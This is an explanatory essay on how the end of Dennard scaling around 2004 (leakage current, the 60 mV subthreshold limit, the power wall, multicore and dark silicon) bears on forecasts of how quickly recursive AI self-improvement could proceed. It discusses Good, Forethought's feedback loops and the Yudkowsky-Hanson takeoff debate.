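# What the end of Dennard scaling implies for forecasting recursive AI self-improvement

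## Dennard scaling and the idea of self-improving AI

Dennard scaling is a rule about shrinking transistors, the basic switches of a computer chip. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage go down together, it switches faster, while the power consumed per square millimetre of chip stays the same. Robert Dennard and five colleagues at IBM published the rule in 1974, and chip makers relied on it for about thirty years. It failed around 2005 because leakage current, which flows through a transistor that should be off or through its insulator, kept them from lowering voltages further.

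Some researchers expect AI systems to take over the research that produces AI, including research on chips, and expect progress to become very fast once they do. Chip history is one of the few sources of evidence on how quickly such research can go, so the failure of Dennard scaling, a hardware trend that had lasted thirty years, matters outside chip engineering. What did that failure show about how fast AI could improve itself?

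### What shrinking a transistor changes

Each transistor in a processor has a source, a drain and, between them, a gate on a thin layer of insulator. The Shape of Code's 2026 blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* explains that a voltage on the gate creates an electric field in the silicon underneath, which switches the flow of electrons between source and drain on or off. The gate voltage at which the transistor switches on is its threshold voltage. A few transistors make a circuit that computes a simple logical function, such as outputting a 1 only if both inputs are 1. A processor contains a very large number of these circuits, all synchronized by a clock.

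A circuit changes its output by charging or discharging the wires and gates that follow it. The charge this takes per volt is the capacitance, and the circuit uses energy proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors need shorter wires between them, so capacitance falls as transistors shrink.

If a transistor shrinks but its voltage stays the same, however, the gate loses some of its control. The source and drain move closer together, the zones of influence around them spread under the gate, and the threshold voltage drops. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (a MOSFET is the kind of transistor just described), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) addressed this problem by changing three things by the same factor, κ (kappa). They divided every dimension by κ, including the thickness of the insulator, divided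 the voltages by κ, and multiplied by κ the concentration of the impurities that give the silicon its electrical properties. Because voltage and distance shrink by the same factor, the electric field at each point stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scale model of the large one.

To test this, they made transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick, so κ was 5. After they rescaled voltage and current by a factor of five, the measured curves for the two sets were quite similar. The threshold voltage had also fallen by a factor of five. Only the small current below the threshold did not scale, and this leakage later ended the rule.

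The rules for whole circuits follow from the same three changes. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report on the slowdown by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, reprints these rules and gives 1.4 as the typical κ from one chip generation to the next.

| Quantity | Change | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 0.71 |
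| Delay of a circuit | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

The delay is voltage times capacitance divided by current. All three fall by a factor of 1.4, so the delay does too, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The energy of one switching event is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls to about 0.36 times its previous value (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71). Each transistor now switches 1.4 times as often at 0.36 times the energy, so it uses about half the power. It also takes up half the area, so twice as many transistors fit in the same space and their total power stays about the same.

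An appendix to the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) gives the same result as a product of four factors: κ² for the number of circuits per area, 1/κ for capacitance, κ for clock speed and 1/κ² for voltage squared, which multiply to 1. Suppose an imaginary chip has 100 million transistors and runs at 1 gigahertz on 50 watts. One generation later, a chip of the same size has about 200 million transistors and runs at 1.4 gigahertz, still on 50 watts. If the voltage cannot fall, the voltage factor becomes 1 and the new chip needs nearly 100 watts.

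*A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (Bohr, 2007) describes how the rules became a roadmap for the industry, which introduced a new generation about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s and every two years later. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) estimates that the main transistor dimensions had shrunk about a hundredfold since the early 1970s. That is roughly fourteen successive reductions by a factor of 1.4.

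Chip makers never followed the rules exactly. They held the supply voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s so that new chips would work in existing systems. They also raised clock frequencies faster than the rules assumed. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper on the standard type of chip circuit, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found that clock frequency had about doubled with each generation, while the ideal rule gives a factor of 1.4, and that power per area had risen thirtyfold since the mid-1980s. They wrote that designers still "could count on technology rescuing design projects" that missed their targets for speed or power. By the time voltages stopped falling, the hottest processors were already close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the limit for cooling with air, so chip makers had little room left to raise power.

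### Four trends that parted ways

While Dennard scaling held, nearly everything about chips improved at once, and people came to call all of it "Moore's law". Strictly, Moore's law refers to the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (Jani, 2021) records that the count rose from 2,300 in Intel's first microprocessor to 54 billion five decades later, which works out to one doubling about every two years.

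Clock frequency largely sets a chip's serial speed, meaning how fast it carries out steps that must follow one another. Using clock rate as its measure, the National Research Council estimated that single-processor performance grew about 100-fold per decade before 2004. It found and forecast growth of only about twofold per decade after that. The year of the break depends on the measure. Kogge's lecture slides, *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design* (2011), also date it to 2004, while The Shape of Code puts the halt in 2007.

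The third trend is the energy a chip uses per operation. The Shape of Code fits two curves to the energy a transistor uses to switch, and they correspond to a fall of about 41% a year at first and about 20% a year later. A teaching page, Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, shows how this slowdown affected clock speed. Each generation once allowed 2.8 times (1.4 cubed) as many switching events per unit of energy, enough to run twice as many transistors 1.4 times faster. Later generations allowed only twice as many, so a chip with double the transistors could not run them any faster without using more power.

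AI chips have improved rather faster than these figures for single transistors would suggest. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) reports a larger gain than the 25% or so that a 20% yearly fall in switching energy would give by itself.

The last trend, computing per dollar, is the closest to what an AI company cares about when it buys chips. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, divided the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the result rose by about 49% a year, with a range of 36% to 66%, doubling every 1.7 years. It was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These are peak figures from specification sheets, and real workloads can get much less. Computing per dollar has also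 risen over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 chip has about 200 times the performance of its P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation.

Around 2005, clock frequency stalled and energy per operation began to fall more slowly. Transistor counts and computing per dollar kept rising, and many of the extra transistors went into additional processor cores working in parallel.

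### Machines that design better machines

The idea of self-improving AI is older than Dennard's rule. I. J. Good was a mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same in turn. Good wrote that the outcome would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

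This process is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion, in current usage, occurs when this process speeds up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months or less. Takeoff is the transition from AI that can do much of human research work to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades.

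Good's argument is compatible with either a fast or a slow takeoff. Suppose that the first machine takes a year to design its successor and that each later machine needs half the time of the one before. Any number of rounds would then take less than two years in total. But if each round also contains a step that nobody can get below six months, such as building and installing a piece of equipment, ten rounds take at least five years, no matter how clever the designers become. The length of takeoff therefore depends a great deal on which steps a round contains. The LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* sketches an abrupt version in which the AI already has enormous computing power and uses it to look for better algorithms, so it avoids the delay that an AI waiting for better chips would face.

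*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, sorts the possible steps into three feedback loops, each with its own delay.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, which produces better AI on the same chips. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though some improvements to a finished model take much less time.

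In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print their patterns). The same number of factories then produces better chips, and AI running on those chips does better chip research. Each improvement is delayed while the companies fit the new technology into their factories and make a stock of chips, which Forethought estimates takes many months.

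The chip production loop increases the number of chips. AI and robots build more chip factories, starting with mining the raw materials, and these factories make more chips to run more AI. A new factory takes years to build. The chips also need data centres, and according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a gigawatt data centre, the scale of the largest ones, takes about two years to build.

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in this order. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own staff doing it. Chip research is harder for outsiders to learn because specialists pass much of the knowledge to one another inside chip companies, and its experiments have to be physical. Better AI might also shorten today's delays. In one Forethought scenario, software progress alone multiplies effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by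 a million or more within months, and the resulting AI then speeds up the two chip loops. In another, software gains slow down after a factor of about a thousand. Further progress then has to come from chips and starts somewhat slowly.

Dennard scaling bears on the chip technology loop. While the rule held, chip engineers knew roughly what the next generation should look like and what gains it would bring. They still had to solve the hard problem of manufacturing smaller parts, but they did not need a new principle for the transistor each time. After the rule failed, they needed new materials and structures. In 2007, for example, manufacturers redesigned the gate and replaced its insulator with one based on hafnium, a metal that Dennard's rule had not called for.

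A change like that takes longer than the delay Forethought assigns to the loop. The "many months" begin when the new technology is ready for the factory, but a full transition, from the first research demonstration to volume production, also includes the time researchers need to find out whether a material works and how to make it reliably. Forethought grants that basic materials science can feed into chips with very long delays. But it treats such science as a smaller source of progress than chip design and the research at ASML, so it does not expect the loop to move at the pace of its slowest part. That is plausible for an ordinary generation of chips, but less clearly right when the existing transistor has reached a physical limit, because a better chip design cannot replace a working insulator.

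## How leakage current stopped voltages from falling

Early chips leaked too little current to matter, but by about 2004 leakage had almost stopped supply voltages from falling.

Physical, engineering and economic limits all played a part, and they affect forecasts of how fast AI could improve chips differently. A physical limit holds for every device of a given type, however good its design. An engineering limit lasts until researchers find a better material or design, so faster research would remove it sooner. Engineers know how to get past an economic limit, but only at a price that buyers will not pay.

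### Why a lower voltage brings more leakage

When a transistor is on, the current it delivers is roughly proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold voltage. Suppose a chip has a 1-volt supply and a 0.3-volt threshold, and for the next generation its designers divide the supply by 1.4 but leave the threshold alone. The difference shrinks from 0.7 to 0.41 volts, and each circuit takes about 20% longer to switch than it would if the threshold had been lowered too. After a second such reduction, it takes 70% longer, which cancels most of the speed gained from smaller transistors. To keep that speed, designers have to lower the threshold as well.

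The threshold corresponds to the height of an energy barrier between source and drain, which the gate lowers to turn the transistor on. When the barrier is up, an electron of average energy cannot cross it. But heat gives a few electrons much more energy than the average, and these still get over. Cheung, in *On the 60 mV/dec @300 K Limit for MOSFET Subthreshold Swing*, derives the size of this leak from the way energy is spread among the electrons. The number of electrons above a given energy falls exponentially as that energy rises, so the leakage current I depends on the barrier height V as

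I ∝ e^(−qV/kT)

Here q is the charge of an electron, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature (300 kelvin), kT/q is about 26 millivolts. To cut the current to a tenth, the barrier must rise by

S = (kT/q) × ln 10 ≈ 26 mV × 2.3 ≈ 60 mV

Engineers call S the subthreshold swing. When S is 60 millivolts, lowering the threshold voltage by that amount multiplies the leakage current by ten, and lowering it by 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by 10^(100/60), or about 46.

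Real transistors have a larger swing because only part of the gate voltage acts on the barrier. The National Research Council allows for this with a factor of about 1.3, which gives 78 millivolts at room temperature. Working chips are also hot, and at 100 °C the same formula gives about 96 millivolts. This is why a common rule of thumb says that leakage rises tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. With a threshold of 300 millivolts, a swing of 60 millivolts reduces the current by a factor of 100,000, and a swing of 100 reduces it by a factor of 1,000. The real transistor therefore leaks a hundred times as much as the ideal one to begin with, although its leakage rises by a factor of 10 rather than 46 when the threshold drops by 100 millivolts.

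When thresholds were around 800 millivolts, leakage could grow tenfold several times over before it mattered. The table shows how abruptly that changes for an imaginary chip whose designers keep dividing all voltages by 1.4. It assumes a swing of 100 millivolts, and leakage equal to 5% of active power (the power used for switching) when the threshold reaches 300 millivolts.

| Threshold voltage | Leakage relative to active power |
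|---|---|
| 420 mV | 0.3% |
| 300 mV | 5% |
| 214 mV | 36% |
| 153 mV | 147% |

Leakage goes from negligible to dominant in three generations, or about six years.

Designers had some choice in how much leakage to accept. A lower threshold voltage allows a lower supply voltage at the same speed, which saves switching energy but adds leakage. According to Horowitz and colleagues, total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of active power, and it varies by less than 10% as leakage ranges from 20% to 100% of active power. In 2003, Shekhar Borkar, Intel's director of circuit research, wrote in ACM Queue's *Getting Gigascale Chips* that leakage was approaching half of total power, and that beyond this point it makes no sense to lower the voltage further. At half of total power, leakage equals active power, which is the upper end of the range Horowitz and colleagues gave.

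Dennard and colleagues reported that fast processors reached their best balance of speed and power in the 90-nanometre generation (named for a nominal feature size), at a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. At a lower voltage, the same speed would have taken more total power because of the swing, which is set by physics. Slower chips can run at lower voltages. Designers can set the supply below the threshold voltage, which halves the energy per operation compared with an efficient low-voltage chip but makes the chip 100 to 1,000 times slower.

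### Why better design cannot remove the limit

The formula for the ideal swing contains only the temperature and two constants of nature, so shrinking or reshaping the transistor cannot bring the swing below 60 millivolts at room temperature. Better gate control can reduce the factor of 1.3 towards 1, but not below it. The National Research Council points out that transistors made from nanotubes, nanowires or graphene have the same problem, because they also control current by raising and lowering an energy barrier. In one comparison of exotic materials, the best improved on silicon by only about a factor of two at the same power.

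A transistor that works differently can beat the 60-millivolt limit, but chip makers had none ready in 2004. Cheung himself proposes making the source from a metal such as nickel, in which the number of electrons can fall faster than exponentially with energy. He concedes that this "may or may not be possible", because nobody knows whether the metal keeps this property where it touches the silicon. van Gerven (2024), in *Nanowire transistor escapes the Boltzmann tyranny*, reports on a transistor that beats the limit without major sacrifices elsewhere.

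Chip makers could in principle have reduced the swing by cooling their chips, because it is proportional to absolute temperature. At −50 °C its ideal value falls to about 44 millivolts. Dennard and colleagues describe test circuits designed for that temperature that used about 2.5 times less energy per operation than similar circuits running at the same speed at 100 °C. But refrigeration uses power and costs money, usually far more than it saves, and the problem is worst for small and medium-sized systems. The limit at any given temperature is physical, but chip makers avoided lowering the temperature mostly for economic reasons.

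Manufacturing variation made the problem worse. Leakage varied about tenfold between chips of the same design, which corresponds to a difference of about 100 millivolts in threshold voltage. Designers had to raise the threshold to keep the leakiest chips within the leakage limit, and then needed a higher supply voltage to keep the slowest chips fast enough. This variation was an engineering limit, and without it chips could have done the same work at the same speed with half the energy.

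### The leak through the gate insulator

Dennard's rule also requires a thinner insulator under the gate in each generation, so that the gate keeps control of the barrier. For decades that insulator was silicon dioxide. The Shape of Code says that silicon dioxide leaks significantly when it is less than seven atoms thick, and Kogge says that chip makers' insulators eventually became only about four atomic layers thick.

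The current through such a thin layer comes from quantum tunnelling. An electron has no sharply defined position, so it has a small chance of appearing on the far side of a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. This chance grows exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. Thompson, Packan and Bohr, in *MOS Scaling*, called the resulting current a fundamental limit for silicon dioxide and named new insulating materials as a solution.

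A new insulating material can reduce tunnelling without weakening the gate's control. Tunnelling depends strongly on the insulator's thickness, while gate control depends on its capacitance, which is proportional to its dielectric constant (a property of the material) divided by its thickness. Silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of 3.9. An insulator with a constant of 7.8 can be twice as thick and give the gate the same control, while far fewer electrons tunnel through it. The limit was physical for silicon dioxide but an engineering limit for the transistor, and engineers got past it in 2007 with a hafnium-based insulator that took years to develop.

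Even a perfect insulator would be of limited help. In a simulation by Dennard and colleagues, the electrons that leak through an off transistor flow a little below the surface of the silicon, and that extra distance also weakens the gate's control. Doubling the dielectric constant of a 1-nanometre insulator cut the total effective distance between the gate and these electrons by a little over a third, from about 1.5 to 0.95 nanometres.

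The hafnium insulator did not stop the other leak. Electrons with enough energy still crossed the barrier between source and drain, and the 60-millivolt limit still applied, so voltages could not keep falling as transistors shrank.

### What happens when the voltage stays fixed

The effect on power follows from the same arithmetic as Dennard's rule. The table compares one ideal generation with two in which the voltage does not change. The last row uses the imaginary 50-watt chip with 100 million transistors and excludes leakage.

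| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, same clock | Fixed voltage, faster clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage squared | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Power of the 50-watt chip | 50 W | 70 W | 100 W |

If clock speed keeps rising, power per area doubles with every generation. After two generations the 50-watt chip needs 200 watts, well beyond the roughly 130 watts that air cooling can remove.

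If the chip has to stay at 50 watts, its designers can run only half of the transistors at the faster clock, or about 70% of them at the old one. Either way, the chip does about 1.4 times as much work as its predecessor, compared with 2.8 times under Dennard scaling.

### The power limit of 2004 to 2007

Supply voltages followed this course fairly closely. From the mid-1990s they fell by about 30% per generation, close to the ideal rule. Kogge uses a trend for the years after 2004 that works out to a fall of about 7% per generation. His lectures list 1.8 volts for high-performance processors in 2000 and 1.1 volts in 2005, and the industry's 2013 roadmap, which he reproduces, still projected 0.7 volts for 2024.

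Power had become a problem well before voltages stalled. The thirtyfold rise in power per area since the mid-1980s came mainly from designers splitting each instruction into more and shorter steps, which let the clock run faster than smaller transistors alone would have allowed. At the end of the 1980s, one clock cycle lasted as long as 60 to 90 delays of a basic circuit, according to the National Research Council. By 2003–2004 it lasted only 12 to 25. If both chips were built in the same technology, Intel's Pentium 4 would be about 6 times as fast as its 1989 i486 but would use 23 times as much power.

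Without these methods, the stall in voltage would have mattered much less at first. A thirtyfold rise in power density is about five doublings, and at a fixed voltage each generation with a faster clock doubles power density once. By this rough count, more cautious designers could have kept raising clock frequencies for another five generations, or about ten years, before reaching the same power density, though their chips would have been slower throughout the 1990s. The physical limit on leakage explains why voltages stopped falling, but clock speeds stopped rising so suddenly in 2004 in large part because designers had already used so much of the available cooling capacity.

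In 2003 a Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 gigahertz and used about 75 watts. Intel planned to push the same approach further with its successor, Tejas, but cancelled it in May 2004, along with Jayhawk, a related server chip. MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004) quotes a New York Times report that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall".

Intel's own explanations were less clear. A spokesman told IT World Canada that the cancellation had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties, and that dual-core chips made more business sense. The same article mentions reports that both cancelled chips used even more power than the then-current Pentium 4. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* also linked the decision to power consumption and to trouble making high-frequency chips in the 90-nanometre process.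 Later Paul Otellini, a senior Intel executive, spoke of "hitting a power wall" but denied that the 90-nanometre process had a power problem. A critic quoted in InternetNews' *Intel's Menu Chocked with Dual-Core, Mobile Chips* argued that a company has a power problem if it must change its plans because faster chips would need too much power.

The critic's argument is more convincing, because Intel soon gave up on higher clock speeds as well. It had promised a 4-gigahertz Pentium for the end of 2004, then postponed it to early 2005. In October 2004, Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) relayed press reports that the company had cancelled the chip. Intel's fastest processor at the time ran at 3.6 gigahertz, and clock frequencies levelled off near 4 gigahertz.

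This last limit was largely economic. Engineers already knew how to remove more heat, for example by running liquid through tiny grooves in the back of a chip. But for an ordinary desktop computer, the extra cooling and electricity would have cost more than a somewhat faster clock was worth. Improving the processor's design was often cheaper. Borkar's article in ACM Queue compares a 2.4-gigahertz Pentium 4, which used 60 to 70 watts, with Intel's Centrino laptop processor. The Centrino ran at only 1.6 to 1.7 gigahertz and used 22 watts, but it was about as fast on calculations with whole numbers.

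### Several cores, and transistors left dark

Chip makers could still fit twice as many transistors on a chip in each generation, but they needed a way to use them without a faster clock. Making a single processor more complex was inefficient, because doubling a processor's logic makes it only about 40% faster, according to a rule of thumb known at Intel as Pollack's rule. Borkar estimated that two smaller processors on the same chip could deliver 70% to 80% more performance than one.

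Parallel processors also save energy. A circuit that runs more slowly can run at a lower voltage, so two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less power. Researchers had argued for such chips since the mid-1990s, but they got little attention while single processors were improving by more than 50% a year. After Tejas, Intel brought forward its dual-core designs by 12 to 18 months and, eWeek reported, planned to have them in its whole range by the end of 2005. IBM and Sun Microsystems had already made the change in their own processors.

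Multiple cores speed up only the work that a program can divide among them, so software written for one processor gained little from the new chips until programmers rewrote it.

The power problem also returned, because each new generation had more cores than the chip's power limit allowed to run at full speed. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) warned that the failure of Dennard scaling might soon limit the number of useful cores, just as it had limited the speed of a single core. "Dark silicon" is the part of a chip that must be switched off at any moment to stay within the power limit. *Power challenges may end the multicore era*, a later version of the study, estimated that as much as half of a chip might be dark within three generations. The share is even higher if voltage stays fixed. The fraction of transistors that can run at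 the old clock speed then falls to 71% of its previous value with each generation, which leaves 36% running and 64% dark after three. The actual dark share can be lower, because voltages still fell slightly and designers can choose simpler cores that use less power.

Esmaeilzadeh and his co-authors feared that dark silicon could make further shrinking uneconomic, because nobody wants to pay for transistors that cannot be used. Electronic Design replied that transistors had become so cheap by the 28-nanometre generation that it made sense to include functions customers would rarely use. This is true as long as each new generation makes transistors cheaper and designers can find specialised circuits worth adding. But energy per operation still limits customers who need every transistor working at once.

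## The two opposing arguments from chip history

The end of Dennard scaling stopped the rise in clock speeds, but chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip. People who forecast AI have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some point to the regular doubling and argue that automated researchers running on ever better chips would improve those chips faster and faster. Others point to the lost gains in speed, and the years engineers needed to replace them, and argue that AI would improve itself slowly.

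### Researchers who run on their own chips

In a late 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that recursive self-improvement would be fast. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in which "foom" means a sudden intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) explains the idea with bonds. A bondholder who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, while one who reinvests it earns more each year, so their wealth grows exponentially. Yudkowsky has the second case in mind, where gains keep feeding back into the process that produces them.

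To judge whether chip progress was already such a loop, he imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years earlier or ten years later. He guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to about 19 with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones. If so, better computers did little to help engineers improve the next ones.

The loop becomes much stronger if the researchers are software and run on the chips they design. Human researchers think at a constant speed, so the record of Moore's law fits equally well whether chips improve with calendar time or with the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting. Yudkowsky finds the second far more plausible, because researchers cause the progress. Suppose each doubling of chip speed takes 18 months of the researchers' own time, and they move to the new chips after every doubling.

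| Researchers' speed | Calendar time for the next doubling | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2× | 9 months | 27 months |
| 4× | 4.5 months | 31.5 months |
| 8× | 2.3 months | 33.8 months |
| 64× | 9 days | 35.7 months |

The total never passes 36 months, however many doublings follow.

Yudkowsky also gives a continuous version. Let t be calendar time, y the time that has passed for the researchers, and s the speed of their computers. For human researchers y equals t, and Moore's law is s = e^t in suitable units. If progress really depends on the researchers' time, the law becomes s = e^y. Researchers who run on these computers experience s units of time for every unit on the calendar, so

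dy/dt = s = e^y

Moving y to one side gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives −e^(−y) = t − C, where C is a constant, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t) and s = 1/(C − t)

As t approaches C, the denominator approaches zero and the computers' speed goes to infinity. With a doubling time of 18 months and researchers who start at human speed, C is about 26 months. The stepwise version takes 36 months because its researchers get faster only after each full doubling.

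### What Yudkowsky disowned

Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast. At seventeen, he had first asked what happens "when computers are doing the research", but by 2008 the question sounded "horrifyingly naive" to him. He called the scenario of researchers running on their own chips "not the tiniest bit realistic". Nobody can do infinite computation in finite time, so the growth has to slow at some point. The model also requires the rest of the economy, including robots, sensors, chip factories, investors and customers, to accelerate along with the researchers. And it makes the researchers faster but never smarter, although he expected better-designed minds to matter more than fast ones.

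In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) went further and wrote that he no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role. He argued that a self-improving AI would do better to rewrite its own code or obtain more existing computers than to wait for a factory to make the next generation. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% in an hour. If the AI can keep reinvesting, the hourly return compounds to a factor of about 6,300 in a year.

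He kept one qualitative claim, that if researchers working at a constant speed can double chip performance every 18 months, researchers who speed up as their chips improve should do it considerably faster.

### A ten-year stall

The model can also describe a period in which chips stop improving, as clock speeds did after 2004. Yudkowsky supposes that, with human researchers, Moore's law runs into trouble around 2020 and the next doubling comes only in 2030, after a difficult breakthrough. If the researchers run on chips, they stop getting faster while the chips are stalled. They still need ten years of their own time to find the breakthrough, but this takes less than ten calendar years because they already think faster than humans.

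In the same post, he also considers researchers who receive chips from six doublings ahead and so think 64 times faster. The stall would last about 57 days (10 × 365 / 64) for them, and five years for researchers only twice as fast as humans.

The length of the stall therefore depends heavily on when it begins. In the model, researchers become 64 times faster only after six successful doublings, so a stall that begins before the first doubling lasts the full ten years. AI researchers might still be fast from the start, because a processor performs billions of steps per second and a neuron fires at most about 200 times per second. But that early advantage would come from chips people have already built, and the feedback loop would add nothing until the stall was over.

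Yudkowsky knew that clock speeds had stopped rising, and his 2013 report dates the change to 2004. The 2008 model allows for this because a brain does many things at once, so a simulated brain could run faster on more processors. That works only until every part of the simulation that can run in parallel has its own processor. After that, the simulated researchers would think faster only if serial speed rose again.

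He also considered whether chips might become much harder to improve just as AI took over the research, and called this an "unsupported miraculous irregularity". He wrote that difficulty might well rise later, but AI would first collect the gains available up to then. The breakdown of Dennard scaling partly supports him, because its timing had nothing to do with who was doing the research. It would be a coincidence if another such break came exactly when AI took over the research.

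However, a slow takeoff does not require that coincidence. Chips may already have become harder to improve by the time AI takes over the research, in which case AI researchers would start without easy gains to speed them up.

### The argument for a slow takeoff

The opposing argument draws on several writers, and few of them hold all of its premises. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. AI progress needs better hardware.
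2. The period in which hardware improved easily has ended.
3. Each time a basic chip technology reached its limit, its replacement took a decade or more.
4. Much of that time went into physical experiments, equipment and factories, which faster thinking would not shorten.
5. So AI that improves itself will do so over years or decades.

The blog post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* combines premises 1 and 2. It argues that AI grew because processing power grew, and that AI will not advance quickly beyond human level because Moore's law is slowing down. To support this, it quotes a former chief executive of Intel, who said in 2015 that the company's cadence had become closer to two and a half years than two. That slowdown still leaves a 16-fold improvement per decade instead of a 32-fold one, so it is much better evidence for a slower pace than for a halt.

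*Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* defends a more cautious form of premise 2. It cites a theoretical limit on the kind of hardware that has dominated for several decades. According to the post, another kind might replace it, but this possibility is not a strong reason to expect faster growth.

*Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, by contrast, rejects the inference that AI will stall if transistors do. People have wrongly announced the end of Moore's law many times, which is a reason for caution about the next such announcement. A follow-up, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, found that performance had risen so quickly that some of the original claims had become hard to check. Memory chips were an exception, improving only about twofold per decade. Premise 2 can therefore be true of memory, or of clock speeds after 2004, without being true of the computing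 power that AI companies buy.

Premise 3 generalises from cases such as the hafnium insulator. A commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, luzr, mentioned a similar delay in software: Intel had a 32-bit processor in 1986, but 32-bit programs took ten years to become mainstream on personal computers. Multicore chips also took about a decade to reach Intel's main products, but few customers needed them for most of that time. A long gap between an idea and its adoption does not show that a determined effort would have taken as long.

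Premise 4 conflicts most directly with Yudkowsky's model. If half of a ten-year transition were work that faster thinking could not shorten, researchers who think 64 times faster than humans would need five years and a month, compared with 57 days if the whole transition were thinking.

Yudkowsky concedes that faster physicists could not do much to speed up high-energy physics, which has to wait for particle accelerators, and that sensors and robots have improved more slowly than computers. He compares the effect of these slow steps to that of delayed neutrons in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. In that reactor, a small slow part of the loop made the whole loop more than a thousand times slower. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split further atoms. About 0.6% of these neutrons arrive late, and Fermi's reactor could sustain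 its reaction only with their help, so its output doubled every two minutes. If the other neutrons alone had multiplied at the same rate, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

His main reply is that thinking is usually the bottleneck, since most laboratories leave their equipment idle at night while their researchers sleep. Telescopes are an exception, and astronomers schedule every minute of their use. He argues that an AI would invest in faster equipment if slow equipment became the bottleneck, but adds that this would not guarantee fast progress, because building equipment takes longer than rewriting an algorithm. Chip factories, however, run day and night, which by his own reasoning is a sign that equipment is the bottleneck in chip manufacturing.

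### Measured trends and their causes

Hanson objected more to Yudkowsky's method of forecasting than to his claims about chips. He favours what psychologists call the outside view, an estimate based on how similar cases turned out. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining each step of this year's.

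In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson applies this to AI. A takeoff would be a sudden, lasting increase in the growth of the world's overall capacity, and he counts three in the last few million years: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. Dozens of factors that affect growth came and went in the same period without causing a takeoff. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more new factor, and Hanson thinks it is unlikely to be enough. He calls the three events a "useful if weak" guide.

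From the same record, Hanson estimated in 2008 that the next transition would take a few years at most, and that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, would afterwards double every week to every month. His evidence therefore gives little support to the conclusion that a takeoff would last decades. He does reject the idea that one small project could overtake the rest of the world in something like a weekend.

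He also argues that forecasters should rely on abstractions that a community of researchers has tested against data, such as those of growth economics, and distrust new ones invented for a distant future. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they neglect this rule. Moore's law meets this standard because anyone can count transistors, but "difficulty" and "researchers' time", the quantities in Yudkowsky's model, are much harder to measure.

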